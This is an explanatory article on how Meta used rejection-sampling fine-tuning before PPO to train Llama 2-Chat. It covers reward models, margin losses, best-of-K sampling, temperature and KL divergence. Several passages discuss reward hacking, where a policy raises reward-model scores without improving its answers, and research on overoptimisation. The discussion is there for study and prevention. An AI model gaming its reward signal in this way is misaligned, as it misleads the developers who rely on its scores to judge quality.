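# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning before PPO in Llama 2-Chat

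## What rejection-sampling fine-tuning is and where Llama 2-Chat used it

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on a selection of its own answers. The developer has the model generate several answers to each prompt, scores them with a second model that approximates human judgement, and trains the first model to reproduce the highest-scoring answer. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used the method to build Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2. For most of the project, it was the only method Meta used after the initial training on human-written answers. Late in the project, Meta added Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm then standard for this purpose, and applied it after rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

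The method is still in use. *C2* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, compares two scoring models by having each pick the best of eight answers per prompt and then fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on the picks. But Manning's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* calls it one of the least documented methods in its field and reports no canonical implementation. Meta's account, including its gaps, is therefore worth following closely.

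### The parts of the method

A chat model starts as a pretrained model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. For example, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a later pretrained model from Meta completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with the right name, then continues with an executive order, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar for 2009.

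Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to reproduce those answers token by token. Meta began with public instruction data but judged much of the third-party material too low in quality and too narrow for dialogue. It set aside millions of these examples and used a far smaller set from its own vendors, whose annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers. It stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. Training made two passes over the data and computed the loss only on the answer tokens, using the prompt as context. Quality still varied enough between vendors to make a marked difference to the resulting models.

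Meta then manually compared annotators' answers with answers sampled from the SFT model on 180 examples. The model's answers were often competitive, so Touvron and colleagues concluded that annotators' time was better spent comparing answers than writing them. The check was small, but it also bears on the rejection-sampling fine-tuning that followed, because training a model on its own output makes little sense unless some of that output is at least as good as what people would otherwise write.

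A preference comparison is a human judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different variants of the model, and chose one. Touvron and colleagues argue that comparisons can improve a model further than written answers can, because SFT limits a model to the skill of the best annotators, while people can recognise an answer better than any they could write.

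A developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a prompt and answer a single score. Meta trained two, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A reward model is useful because people can compare only a limited number of pairs, while the model can score as many answers as the developer has the computing power to sample.

The literature calls the language model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers on different draws, and a setting called temperature controls how varied they are. Best-of-K sampling draws K answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Lambert distinguishes two uses of this method by whether they change the model. A company can run best-of-K whenever a user asks a question, which requires generating extra answers each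 time and leaves the model unchanged, or it can change the model by fine-tuning it on the highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

PPO uses the same reward model differently. It samples an answer from the current policy, scores it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make answers that score better than expected more probable and those that score worse less probable. It then samples the next answers from the adjusted policy and repeats the cycle, with a limit on how far each step can go. In Meta's version, PPO generated one answer per prompt, while rejection sampling generated K. A more basic difference is that PPO alternates between sampling and training, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning collects a whole dataset from a fixed policy before training starts.

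### One prompt through a round

Suppose that K is 4 and the prompt is "Why is the sea salty?" The prompt, the answers and the scores that follow are all invented. Sampling from the current model gives these four answers:

- **Answer A:** rain washes salts out of rock, rivers carry them to the sea, and evaporation leaves them behind. Score 0.74.
- **Answer B:** the same explanation, followed by a long list of minerals. Score 0.58.
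- **Answer C:** a single sentence stating that seawater contains sodium chloride. Score 0.31.
- **Answer D:** a confident claim that the salt comes from fish. Score 0.12.

The training set includes only the prompt and answer A, without answers B, C and D or any of the four scores. Fine-tuning treats answer A like an answer written by an annotator, raising the probability of its tokens in the same way. Touvron and colleagues call the top-scoring sample "the new gold standard" for its prompt.

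Because the scores are thrown away, the size of A's lead over the other answers has no effect, and A would have been used in the same way with a score of 0.59. There is also no minimum score, so if all four answers had been variations on the fish theory, the least bad of them would have become the training target. PPO could directly lower the probability of D, whereas fine-tuning on A lowers it only to the extent that A and answers like it take up more of the probability.

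Meta did this for each prompt in a set, then fine-tuned on the selected responses. From here on, a "round" means one full cycle of collecting new preference data, training a new reward model, sampling responses, selecting among them and fine-tuning.

### Why the name misleads

Rejection sampling has a different meaning in statistics, where it is a method for drawing from a distribution that one can evaluate but cannot sample from directly. The statistician draws from an easier distribution, then accepts or rejects each draw using a probability rule chosen so that the accepted draws follow the target distribution. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits the general idea to John von Neumann in 1951.

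Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, applied the original procedure to language models, which makes the two meanings easy to compare. Their easy distribution is the SFT model. Their target is a reweighted version of it, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is a positive number that expresses how little the developer trusts the reward model. The procedure has three steps:

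1. Draw an answer from the SFT model.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Accept the answer if the number is smaller than the ratio of the answer's target probability to M times its SFT probability, where M is the smallest constant that keeps this ratio from exceeding 1.

The SFT probability appears in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio, so it cancels. The chance of accepting a candidate with reward r is therefore exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. The four invented answers have the following chances of acceptance while A is still in the pool.

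| Answer | Score | Chance of acceptance, β = 0.5 | Chance of acceptance, β = 0.05 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 100% | 100% | kept |
| B | 0.58 | 73% | 4% | dropped |
| C | 0.31 | 42% | 0.02% | dropped |
| D | 0.12 | 29% | 0.0004% | dropped |

With β at 0.5, the statistical rule accepts even the fish theory more than a quarter of the time. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes almost certain to reject every answer except the top one, which makes it the same as Meta's. Liu and colleagues therefore treat best-of-K as a special case of their own algorithm, in which the reward model is trusted completely.

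Critics object that selecting answers by reward-model score alone encourages reward hacking, which means raising the score without making the answers better. The objection has some merit, but it applies less when K, the number of answers sampled per prompt, is small. All the candidates come from the policy, so with four samples the winner is just the highest-scoring of four fairly ordinary answers. A larger pool is more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates.

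In Meta's usage, "rejection" means only discarding all but the highest-scoring of K sampled answers. Acceptance isn't random, and the kept answers aren't meant to match a target distribution.

### From SFT to RLHF-V5

Meta named its successive models RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual term for training against a reward model. The paper calls both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO reinforcement-learning algorithms, although the training step in rejection-sampling fine-tuning works like SFT.

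The versions followed the supply of human judgements. Preference comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and as they accumulated Meta could train better reward models and then better chat models. The order of work was this:

1. Pretraining of Llama 2.
2. SFT, ending with the 27,540 annotations.
3. RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V4, with rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone.
4. After that, rejection-sampling fine-tuning followed by PPO, which started from the checkpoint (the saved parameters) that rejection sampling had produced.

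After RLHF-V3, Meta added a smaller step called Ghost Attention, which trains the model to keep following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" over many turns of conversation. It also involved sampling answers from the latest model and fine-tuning on them, and Touvron and colleagues compare it to rejection sampling.

The paper describes the fourth stage only briefly. Meta applied PPO to the rejection-sampling checkpoint "before sampling again", which implies that a PPO-trained model could supply the answers for a further round of selection. The paper does not report how many times Meta repeated this larger loop or why it introduced PPO at this point and not earlier.

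### The precedents Meta cited

The Llama 2 paper cites two earlier works for best-of-K selection and a third for training on the selected responses, but none of the three closely matches what Meta did.

Meta describes its method of selecting the best of K outputs by reward as consistent with "Bai et al. (2022b)", which its reference list identifies as *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The main text of that paper describes a different procedure, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and the researchers fine-tune on the revisions. They then use a model's judgements between pairs of answers as training data for a reward model. The procedure does not include drawing K answers and keeping the top one.

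The procedure Meta had in mind appears in an earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which Meta lists as "Bai et al. (2022a)". There, "rejection sampling" means drawing several answers, most often 16, from a 52-billion-parameter model and ranking them with a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model. Anthropic did this to give crowdworkers better answers to compare, and collected about 52,000 helpfulness comparisons this way. The two papers share a first author and a year, so Meta most likely cited the wrong one. Liu and colleagues cite the earlier paper when they discuss this use of the term.

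Meta's second precedent for re-ranking is *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), which Meta dates to 2019. Deng and colleagues trained an energy function, in effect a classifier that gives low values to human-written text and high values to machine-written text. To generate a passage, they sampled a set of candidates from a fixed language model and then drew one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−energy). The candidate with the lowest energy was therefore the most likely choice, but not a certain one. Meta's description of the reward as an energy function is fair once the sign is reversed. Deng and colleagues' target distribution has the same form as the target in the statistical method above, with β equal to 1, so their work is closer to the older meaning of rejection sampling than to Meta's.

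In both precedents, the system selects among candidates while it is producing text, and the language model that wrote them doesn't change. Meta claimed to go "one step further" with Llama 2-Chat by using the selected outputs for a gradient update, which changed the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable.

For this step, the Llama 2 paper cites *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) by Scialom, Dray and colleagues. Scialom, the first author, was also one of the leads on Llama 2. The two methods are only loosely similar. The 2020 system summarises news articles and uses a discriminator, a model trained to tell human summaries from machine ones, to re-rank candidate texts as they are generated word by word. The researchers then retrained the discriminator on the resulting summaries. They did not retrain the summarisation model, and they present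 avoiding that work as an advantage. Meta did the reverse in its fine-tuning step, keeping the scoring model fixed and training the model that generated the text.

The same paper's review of earlier work includes a method closer to Meta's. In 2019, Wen Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a machine translation model on the candidate translation with the highest BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human reference translation. Meta's method has the same outline but replaces BLEU with a reward model trained on human preferences. Other methods, including expert iteration, RAFT and ReST, are even closer to Meta's and also train a model on its own selected outputs.

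## Updating the reward models before each round

Meta began each round of Llama 2-Chat by collecting new comparisons of the latest models' outputs, then trained new reward models on these and the earlier comparisons. Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

### Why an old reward model loses accuracy

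No reward model matches human judgement on every possible answer, and each is most accurate on the kind of answer it was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) formalise this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let π₁ be the policy that wrote the compared answers and πᵢ the policy after further training. The reward-model parameters that give the lowest average error on pairs from π₁ are generally not the best ones for pairs from πᵢ. Collecting more comparisons from π₁ does not fix this, because even an unlimited supply would give the best fit to π₁'s answers rather than πᵢ's. The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, which is hard to dispute.

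To reuse old labels, Ackermann and colleagues weight each old comparison by the probability of its two answers under the current policy, divided by their probability under π₁, and retrain the reward model on the weighted data. They tested this on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter policy, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Plain PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and three stages of training with reweighting in between raised this to 73.6%. Only part of the gain came from reweighting. PPO normally penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, and Ackermann and colleagues also updated that reference at each stage. In a separate single run, updating the reference alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained.

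An experiment at Anthropic gives more direct support for collecting new labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built on about 44,000 comparisons of early outputs. They trained a second policy against a reward model built on the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from early outputs, best-of-K outputs and outputs of policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Both runs used the same settings, so neither the settings nor the amount of data can explain the preference.

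A reward model probably scores answers more reliably during rejection-sampling fine-tuning than during PPO, because rejection sampling takes all its answers from a fixed policy. If the reward model was trained on comparisons from that policy, the answers it scores resemble its training data, whereas each PPO update moves the policy away from the compared answers. This is an inference from the two procedures, and Meta published no measurement of it.

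### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

Meta used different model variants and temperatures to make the two answers in each comparison more diverse. It chose simple comparisons over other formats because they let it cover more prompts. Annotators had to choose one answer, then rate it against the other as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

Safety comparisons followed separate guidelines, which told annotators to write prompts likely to provoke unsafe answers. Annotators also labeled which answers were safe. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18% of the safety data, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed people would also judge the safer answer better.

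The data arrived in 14 weekly batches and came to 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times the size of Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness sets combined. Four of the batches show how the supply changed:

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
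| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

Batches grew because Meta hired more annotators and the existing ones became faster. The first seven weeks supplied a fifth of the total, while the last two supplied almost a third. Training a reward model on everything collected so far therefore emphasised recent answers without any special weighting. Touvron and colleagues attribute the increase in example length to a deliberate increase in multi-turn dialogues. However, the average number of turns was about the same in the first and last batches, so most of the extra length must come from longer turns.

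Meta also asked annotators to begin with fairly simple prompts, then move to complex ones that would teach the model new skills. To check the effect, it sampled answers to the prompts in each batch and scored them with a reward model. Both the highest and median scores fell from batch to batch, which suggests that later prompts were harder. The paper does not report which batches went into which of the five RLHF versions.

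### The ranking loss and its margin

Meta built each reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. This gives the reward model the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge might fail to detect invented facts and give them high scores.

Training uses pairs. For a prompt x, let y_c be the answer the annotator chose and y_r the one the annotator rejected, and let r be the reward model's score. The basic loss is

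−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose y_c. When the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When y_c scores 1 point higher, the prediction is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Training lowers the loss by moving the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

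This basic loss ignores how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. Meta therefore subtracted a margin m, which depends on the rating:

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m).

Suppose again that y_c leads by 1, and that the annotator rated it "significantly better". With a margin of 1 the loss is 0.69, as if the scores were tied, and with a margin of 3 it is 2.13. The reward model then has to separate clearly different answers by a wider gap to reach the same loss. Meta compared two sets of margins with the basic loss on its helpfulness test set, measuring how often the reward model agreed with the annotator:

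| Margins, from strongest to weakest preference | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain is half a point. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch for testing, so the helpfulness test set probably contains at most 14,000 pairs. With 14,000 pairs, an accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Meta tested all three models on the same pairs, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the gain is still small. The margin also pushed scores towards the two extremes, and a larger margin did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes in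 the reward distribution.

Later results on the margin are mixed. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on identical data. The models trained with the basic loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5 on the benchmark RewardBench. A model trained with the loss multiplied by preference strength, so that strong preferences cause larger updates, scored 92.7. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), however, reports better preference modelling when a margin that adapts to preference strength is applied to all the data.

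In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that margins like Meta's are arbitrary, since no model of how people assign ratings explains why "significantly better" should get a margin of 3. They instead learn from the data how large a score gap corresponds to each rating. Their best version beat the margin loss in nine of twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, tied in one and lost in two. Lambert observes that most developers still reduce ratings to a plain choice between two answers.

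### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

An answer can be both very helpful and unsafe. Touvron and colleagues illustrate this with a detailed explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme, which scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that do not run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. A single reward model would have to identify the better answer and determine whether the prompt calls for help or refusal. Researchers at Anthropic had already found that the two goals can conflict sharply, since reward models trained only on helpfulness data performed well below chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true.

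Meta's two reward models shared some training data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data drawn from Meta's safety data and public datasets. The safety model used Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up 10% of the mixture. Including that 10% particularly improved accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. Meta had used the public datasets to train its first reward models, before it had enough data of its own. It kept the datasets because it saw no harm from them and hoped they would make reward hacking harder.

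The safety model also had a loss term that trained it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. This term raised the share of unsafe answers scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%, but raised accuracy on pairs only from 63.7% to 64.5%. A loss that only ranks pairs doesn't set the boundary between safe and unsafe at any particular score, so the extra term matters most when a developer wants to use a fixed cut-off.

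The final models had these accuracies on Meta's two test sets:

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
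| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

Each reward model did better than the other on its own subject, by less than two points on safety pairs and by seven points on helpfulness pairs, so the case for separate models is stronger for helpfulness. GPT-4, which Meta asked to choose the better of two answers, agreed with annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs. With two reward model scores, Meta needed a rule for combining them when it later added PPO.

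### More near ties as the answers improve

The helpfulness model averaged 63.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of its errors came from pairs in which the annotators themselves saw little difference. It was right on 54.7% of those pairs, compared with 80.7% of pairs in which one answer was significantly better. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model.

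That argument weakens as the models improve, because both answers in a pair come from recent models and annotators more often have to choose between two good ones. The share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share of "significantly better" fell. Anthropic's data shows a similar trend. A reward model trained on all of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons was right on 74% of pairs from early models, 70% from best-of-K sampling and 67% from its latest policies.

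Average accuracy can therefore fall even if the reward model has not changed. In a hypothetical batch with equal numbers of the four ratings, the helpfulness model's accuracies would average 66.0%. If a later batch had 10% "significantly better", 20% "better", 30% "slightly better" and 40% near ties, the average would drop to 61.7%. The drop would reflect harder pairs, but it would still matter in practice, because best-of-K selection also compares answers from a single policy, many of them close in quality.

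Some of the errors on near ties come from the labels. Annotators agreed less on similar answers than on different ones, and no reward model can reliably predict a choice on which people disagree. Wang and colleagues had several annotators judge each pair and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after they dropped outlying judgements, pairs with widely scattered ratings and pairs with no clear winner. For Llama 3, Meta filtered out pairs with similar answers. Filtering makes the labels cleaner but also removes examples of the fine distinctions that the reward model increasingly needs to make as the policy improves.

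For Llama 2, Meta found that larger reward models were more accurate and that accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended. More labels would probably have helped, though the published trends are not enough to determine how much of the remaining error was noise that more data could not remove.

### Meta's checks on the scores

Meta used reward-model scores to choose among candidate models within a round, so it needed evidence that a higher score still meant a better answer. It collected test prompts for helpfulness and safety and had three annotators rate each answer on a seven-point scale. Touvron and colleagues plotted the average score at each level of human rating and judged the reward models well calibrated overall. This was useful because Meta had trained the models only to rank pairs of answers but wanted to use a single answer's score as a measure of quality. But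 average scores can follow human ratings even when individual scores vary widely. The averages are also limited evidence about the very highest scores, where Anthropic had found its own reward models less reliable.

To guard against reward hacking, Meta also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on various public preference datasets. If scores from Meta's own reward models had kept rising while those from the general model did not, the divergence would have been a warning of reward hacking. Touvron and colleagues saw no such divergence and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it, but they give no figures for this check. The check was also not fully independent, because Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on public preference data. Any error common to both kinds of model would have gone unnoticed.

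Another check took almost no extra work. When Meta had a new chat model, it used both that model and the previous one to write answers for the next batch of comparisons. Meta could tell from the annotators' choices whether the new model was better on new prompts, and it used the same choices to train the next reward model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated updates prevent divergence. They ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. With only one round of preference data, the larger model's scores for the policy collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds of updates, with each round restarting from the SFT model, the scores stayed positive at similar distances. Training the reward model on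 the comparisons from every round, as Meta did, worked better than using only the newest ones. The gains from repeated updates levelled off after about three rounds, and the policy still exploited the reward model to some extent after four. The results support Meta's explanation but do not establish it for Llama 2-Chat, because the models were small and the method was PPO.

More recent methods update the reward model during training instead of waiting for a new round. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, and reports that earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a model that scores written critiques and updates it at every training iteration, because the critiques change as the policy does.

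*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reduces the need for new human labels by using the reward model's scores on fresh answers to sort them into positive and negative examples for its own further training. This keeps the reward model trained on current outputs, but its consistent mistakes could end up in the new training data. New human comparisons can correct such mistakes, but collecting them takes time and money. It is still unsettled how many comparisons each round needs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds in theory that comparisons closer to the current policy can reduce the mismatch, but does not derive a rule for the number of labels.

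## Sampling several answers and choosing the best

Once the new reward models were ready, Meta applied best-of-K sampling to its most recent chat model. The result depends on K, the number of answers per prompt, and on the temperature. Touvron and colleagues published curves for both settings but did not disclose the K they used in training or list the temperature for each round. They report only that they scored answers with the best reward model available at the time, and they give a rule for combining the helpfulness and safety scores only for PPO.

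### What more samples add

Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and median rewards among the samples for sample sizes from 1 to 100, averaged over their training prompts. With one sample, the two are equal. As the number of samples grows, the maximum keeps rising while the median stays flat, because drawing more answers adds chances of an unusually good one without changing what a typical answer is like. Touvron and colleagues interpret the gap between the curves as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer.

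The actual gain can be smaller than the graph shows. The fine-tuned model may not learn to write answers as good as the selected ones. The same reward model also both selects the answers and produces the scores on the graph, so an answer that it scores too highly looks like an improvement.

The curves end at 100 samples, and Meta discusses temperature for 10 to 100 samples, so the K used in training was probably in that range. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, and warns that using too few makes training biased or noisy.

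A short calculation shows how quickly the returns from sampling more answers diminish. Suppose the scores of a model's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a single answer scores below x. The highest of K independent scores is below x only if all K are, which has probability Φ(x)^K. The second column below gives the expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean score.

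| K | Expected best score | Gain per extra answer since the row above | Chance of outscoring one new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 50% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.34 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.085 | 91% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.025 | 97% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.007 | 99% |

Going from 10 answers to 30 raises the expected best score about as much as going from 4 to 10, but takes 20 more answers instead of 6. For very large K, the expected best score approaches √(2 ln K), so doubling the gain requires raising K to the fourth power.

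The last column does not depend on the normal distribution. If a developer draws K + 1 answers, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the best of the first K beats the remaining one with probability K/(K + 1). Ties lower this figure. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that best-of-K's win rate against the original policy is at most K/(K + 1) when answers are compared by reward-model score.

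### Choosing the temperature

The Llama 2 paper also plots the maximum reward at different temperatures for the SFT model and for an unidentified RLHF version. The best temperature differed between the two. For the RLHF model, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when Meta drew 10 to 100 samples. Touvron and colleagues conclude that a developer with a limited computing budget has to readjust the temperature as the model changes.

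The calculation above suggests why K and temperature interact. The expected best score equals the mean score plus the standard deviation multiplied by the figure for K in the table. A higher temperature usually lowers the mean, because it makes poor answers more likely, but it also increases the spread. In this invented example, the higher temperature costs 0.06 in mean score and adds 0.05 to the standard deviation:

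| Temperature | Mean | Standard deviation | Best of 1 | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The lower temperature is better when the user sees only one answer, but the higher temperature is better when the best answer is chosen from 10 or more candidates. A good temperature for collecting training data can therefore be a poor one for the finished product.

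The same reasoning probably explains why the RLHF model's best temperature is high. Training on selected answers concentrates probability on fewer of them, so samples at an ordinary temperature are similar, and a higher temperature restores some variety. To measure this loss of variety, Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and calculated how much the wording of the answers overlapped. On creative prompts such as "Write a poem", the RLHF models still gave more varied answers as the temperature rose. But on factual questions, such as the capital of a country, later versions increasingly gave the same answer at every temperature.

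No single temperature suits every prompt. At the same temperature, thirty responses to a request for a poem may all differ, while thirty answers to a question about a country's capital may be identical. Choosing among identical answers brings no improvement, even when the answer is wrong.

Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common temperature range for rejection sampling, well below Meta's optimum. Meta's curves plot reward-model scores, not human judgements, so they cannot show how much of the extra reward at 1.3 reflects better answers. High temperatures also produce odd text, which a reward model trained on more ordinary answers may score less accurately. The RAFT paper, which describes a closely related method, includes separate tests of K and temperature.

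### How far selection moves the policy

Choosing the best of K makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, even before any training. The usual measure of this shift is the KL divergence from the original policy, for which many papers use the formula

log K − (K − 1)/K.

The derivation assumes that the policy has so many possible answers that no two draws are the same. Let F be the probability that another draw scores lower than a given answer. Best-of-K multiplies that answer's original probability by K·F^(K−1), because any of the K draws could produce it and the other K − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which equals log K plus K − 1 times the average of log F. For the best of K draws, log F averages −1/K, which gives the formula log K − (K − 1)/K.

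Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound when answers can repeat. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-K can at most make the better answer certain, which doubles its probability, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula grows without limit:

| K | Formula | True value with two equally likely answers |
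|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 |

The formula's error is small when repeated answers are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2K(K − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0002 when K is 10 and δ is one in a million. Long answers to open questions usually meet this condition, but short factual answers often do not. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was clearly too high for "What is the capital of France?" at about 20 samples from a nine-billion-parameter Google model. Meta's finding about factual prompts suggests that the formula would also overstate the KL divergence for Llama 2-Chat on such prompts.

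A small KL divergence is desirable because it suggests the policy has kept most of its other abilities. Beirami and colleagues compared the KL divergence of best-of-K with that of another selection rule, which keeps sampling until an answer passes a minimum score. If one answer in ten passes, this rule takes 10 draws on average, the accepted answer beats a new one 95% of the time, and the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30. Best-of-K takes 19 draws to reach the same win rate, but its KL divergence is only 2.00. For the same improvement, then, a minimum score takes fewer draws on average, while best-of-K changes the policy less. Best-of-K also uses a fixed number of draws per prompt, whereas a model may need a very large number of attempts to pass a minimum score on a hard prompt.

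For Llama 2-Chat, these figures apply only to the selection step. They measure distance from the distribution that produced the samples, so when samples are drawn at a temperature of 1.3, they do not give the distance from the same model at its normal temperature. The fine-tuned model may also end up closer to or further from the original policy than the selected answers are.

### Selecting with an inaccurate reward model

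The expected best scores above are gains in reward-model score. To estimate the gain in quality, suppose that true quality and score are jointly normal across the answers to a prompt, with correlation ρ. The helpfulness reward model's 63.2% agreement with annotators then gives an estimate of ρ:

1. For any two answers, the difference in quality and the difference in score are also jointly normal with correlation ρ.
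2. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. The probability of this is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.
3. Setting this probability to 0.632 gives ρ ≈ 0.40.
4. An answer that scores s standard deviations above the mean has an average quality of ρs standard deviations above the mean.

Best-of-10 therefore gains about 0.40 × 1.54 ≈ 0.62 standard deviations of true quality, not 1.54.

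| K | Gain in quality with a perfect reward model | Gain in quality with ρ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

On these assumptions, picking from 100 answers with Meta's reward model gains about as much as picking from four with a perfect model. Improving accuracy can help more than adding samples. A reward model that was right on 70% of pairs would have a ρ of about 0.59 and gain 0.90 from 10 answers, more than the less accurate model gains from 30. This supports Meta's decision to spend so much on new comparisons and retraining.

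*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a similar result by treating the score as true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high score then raises both in proportion to their variances. When ρ is 0.40, only 16% of the variance in scores comes from true reward, so most of the winning answer's lead in score is noise.

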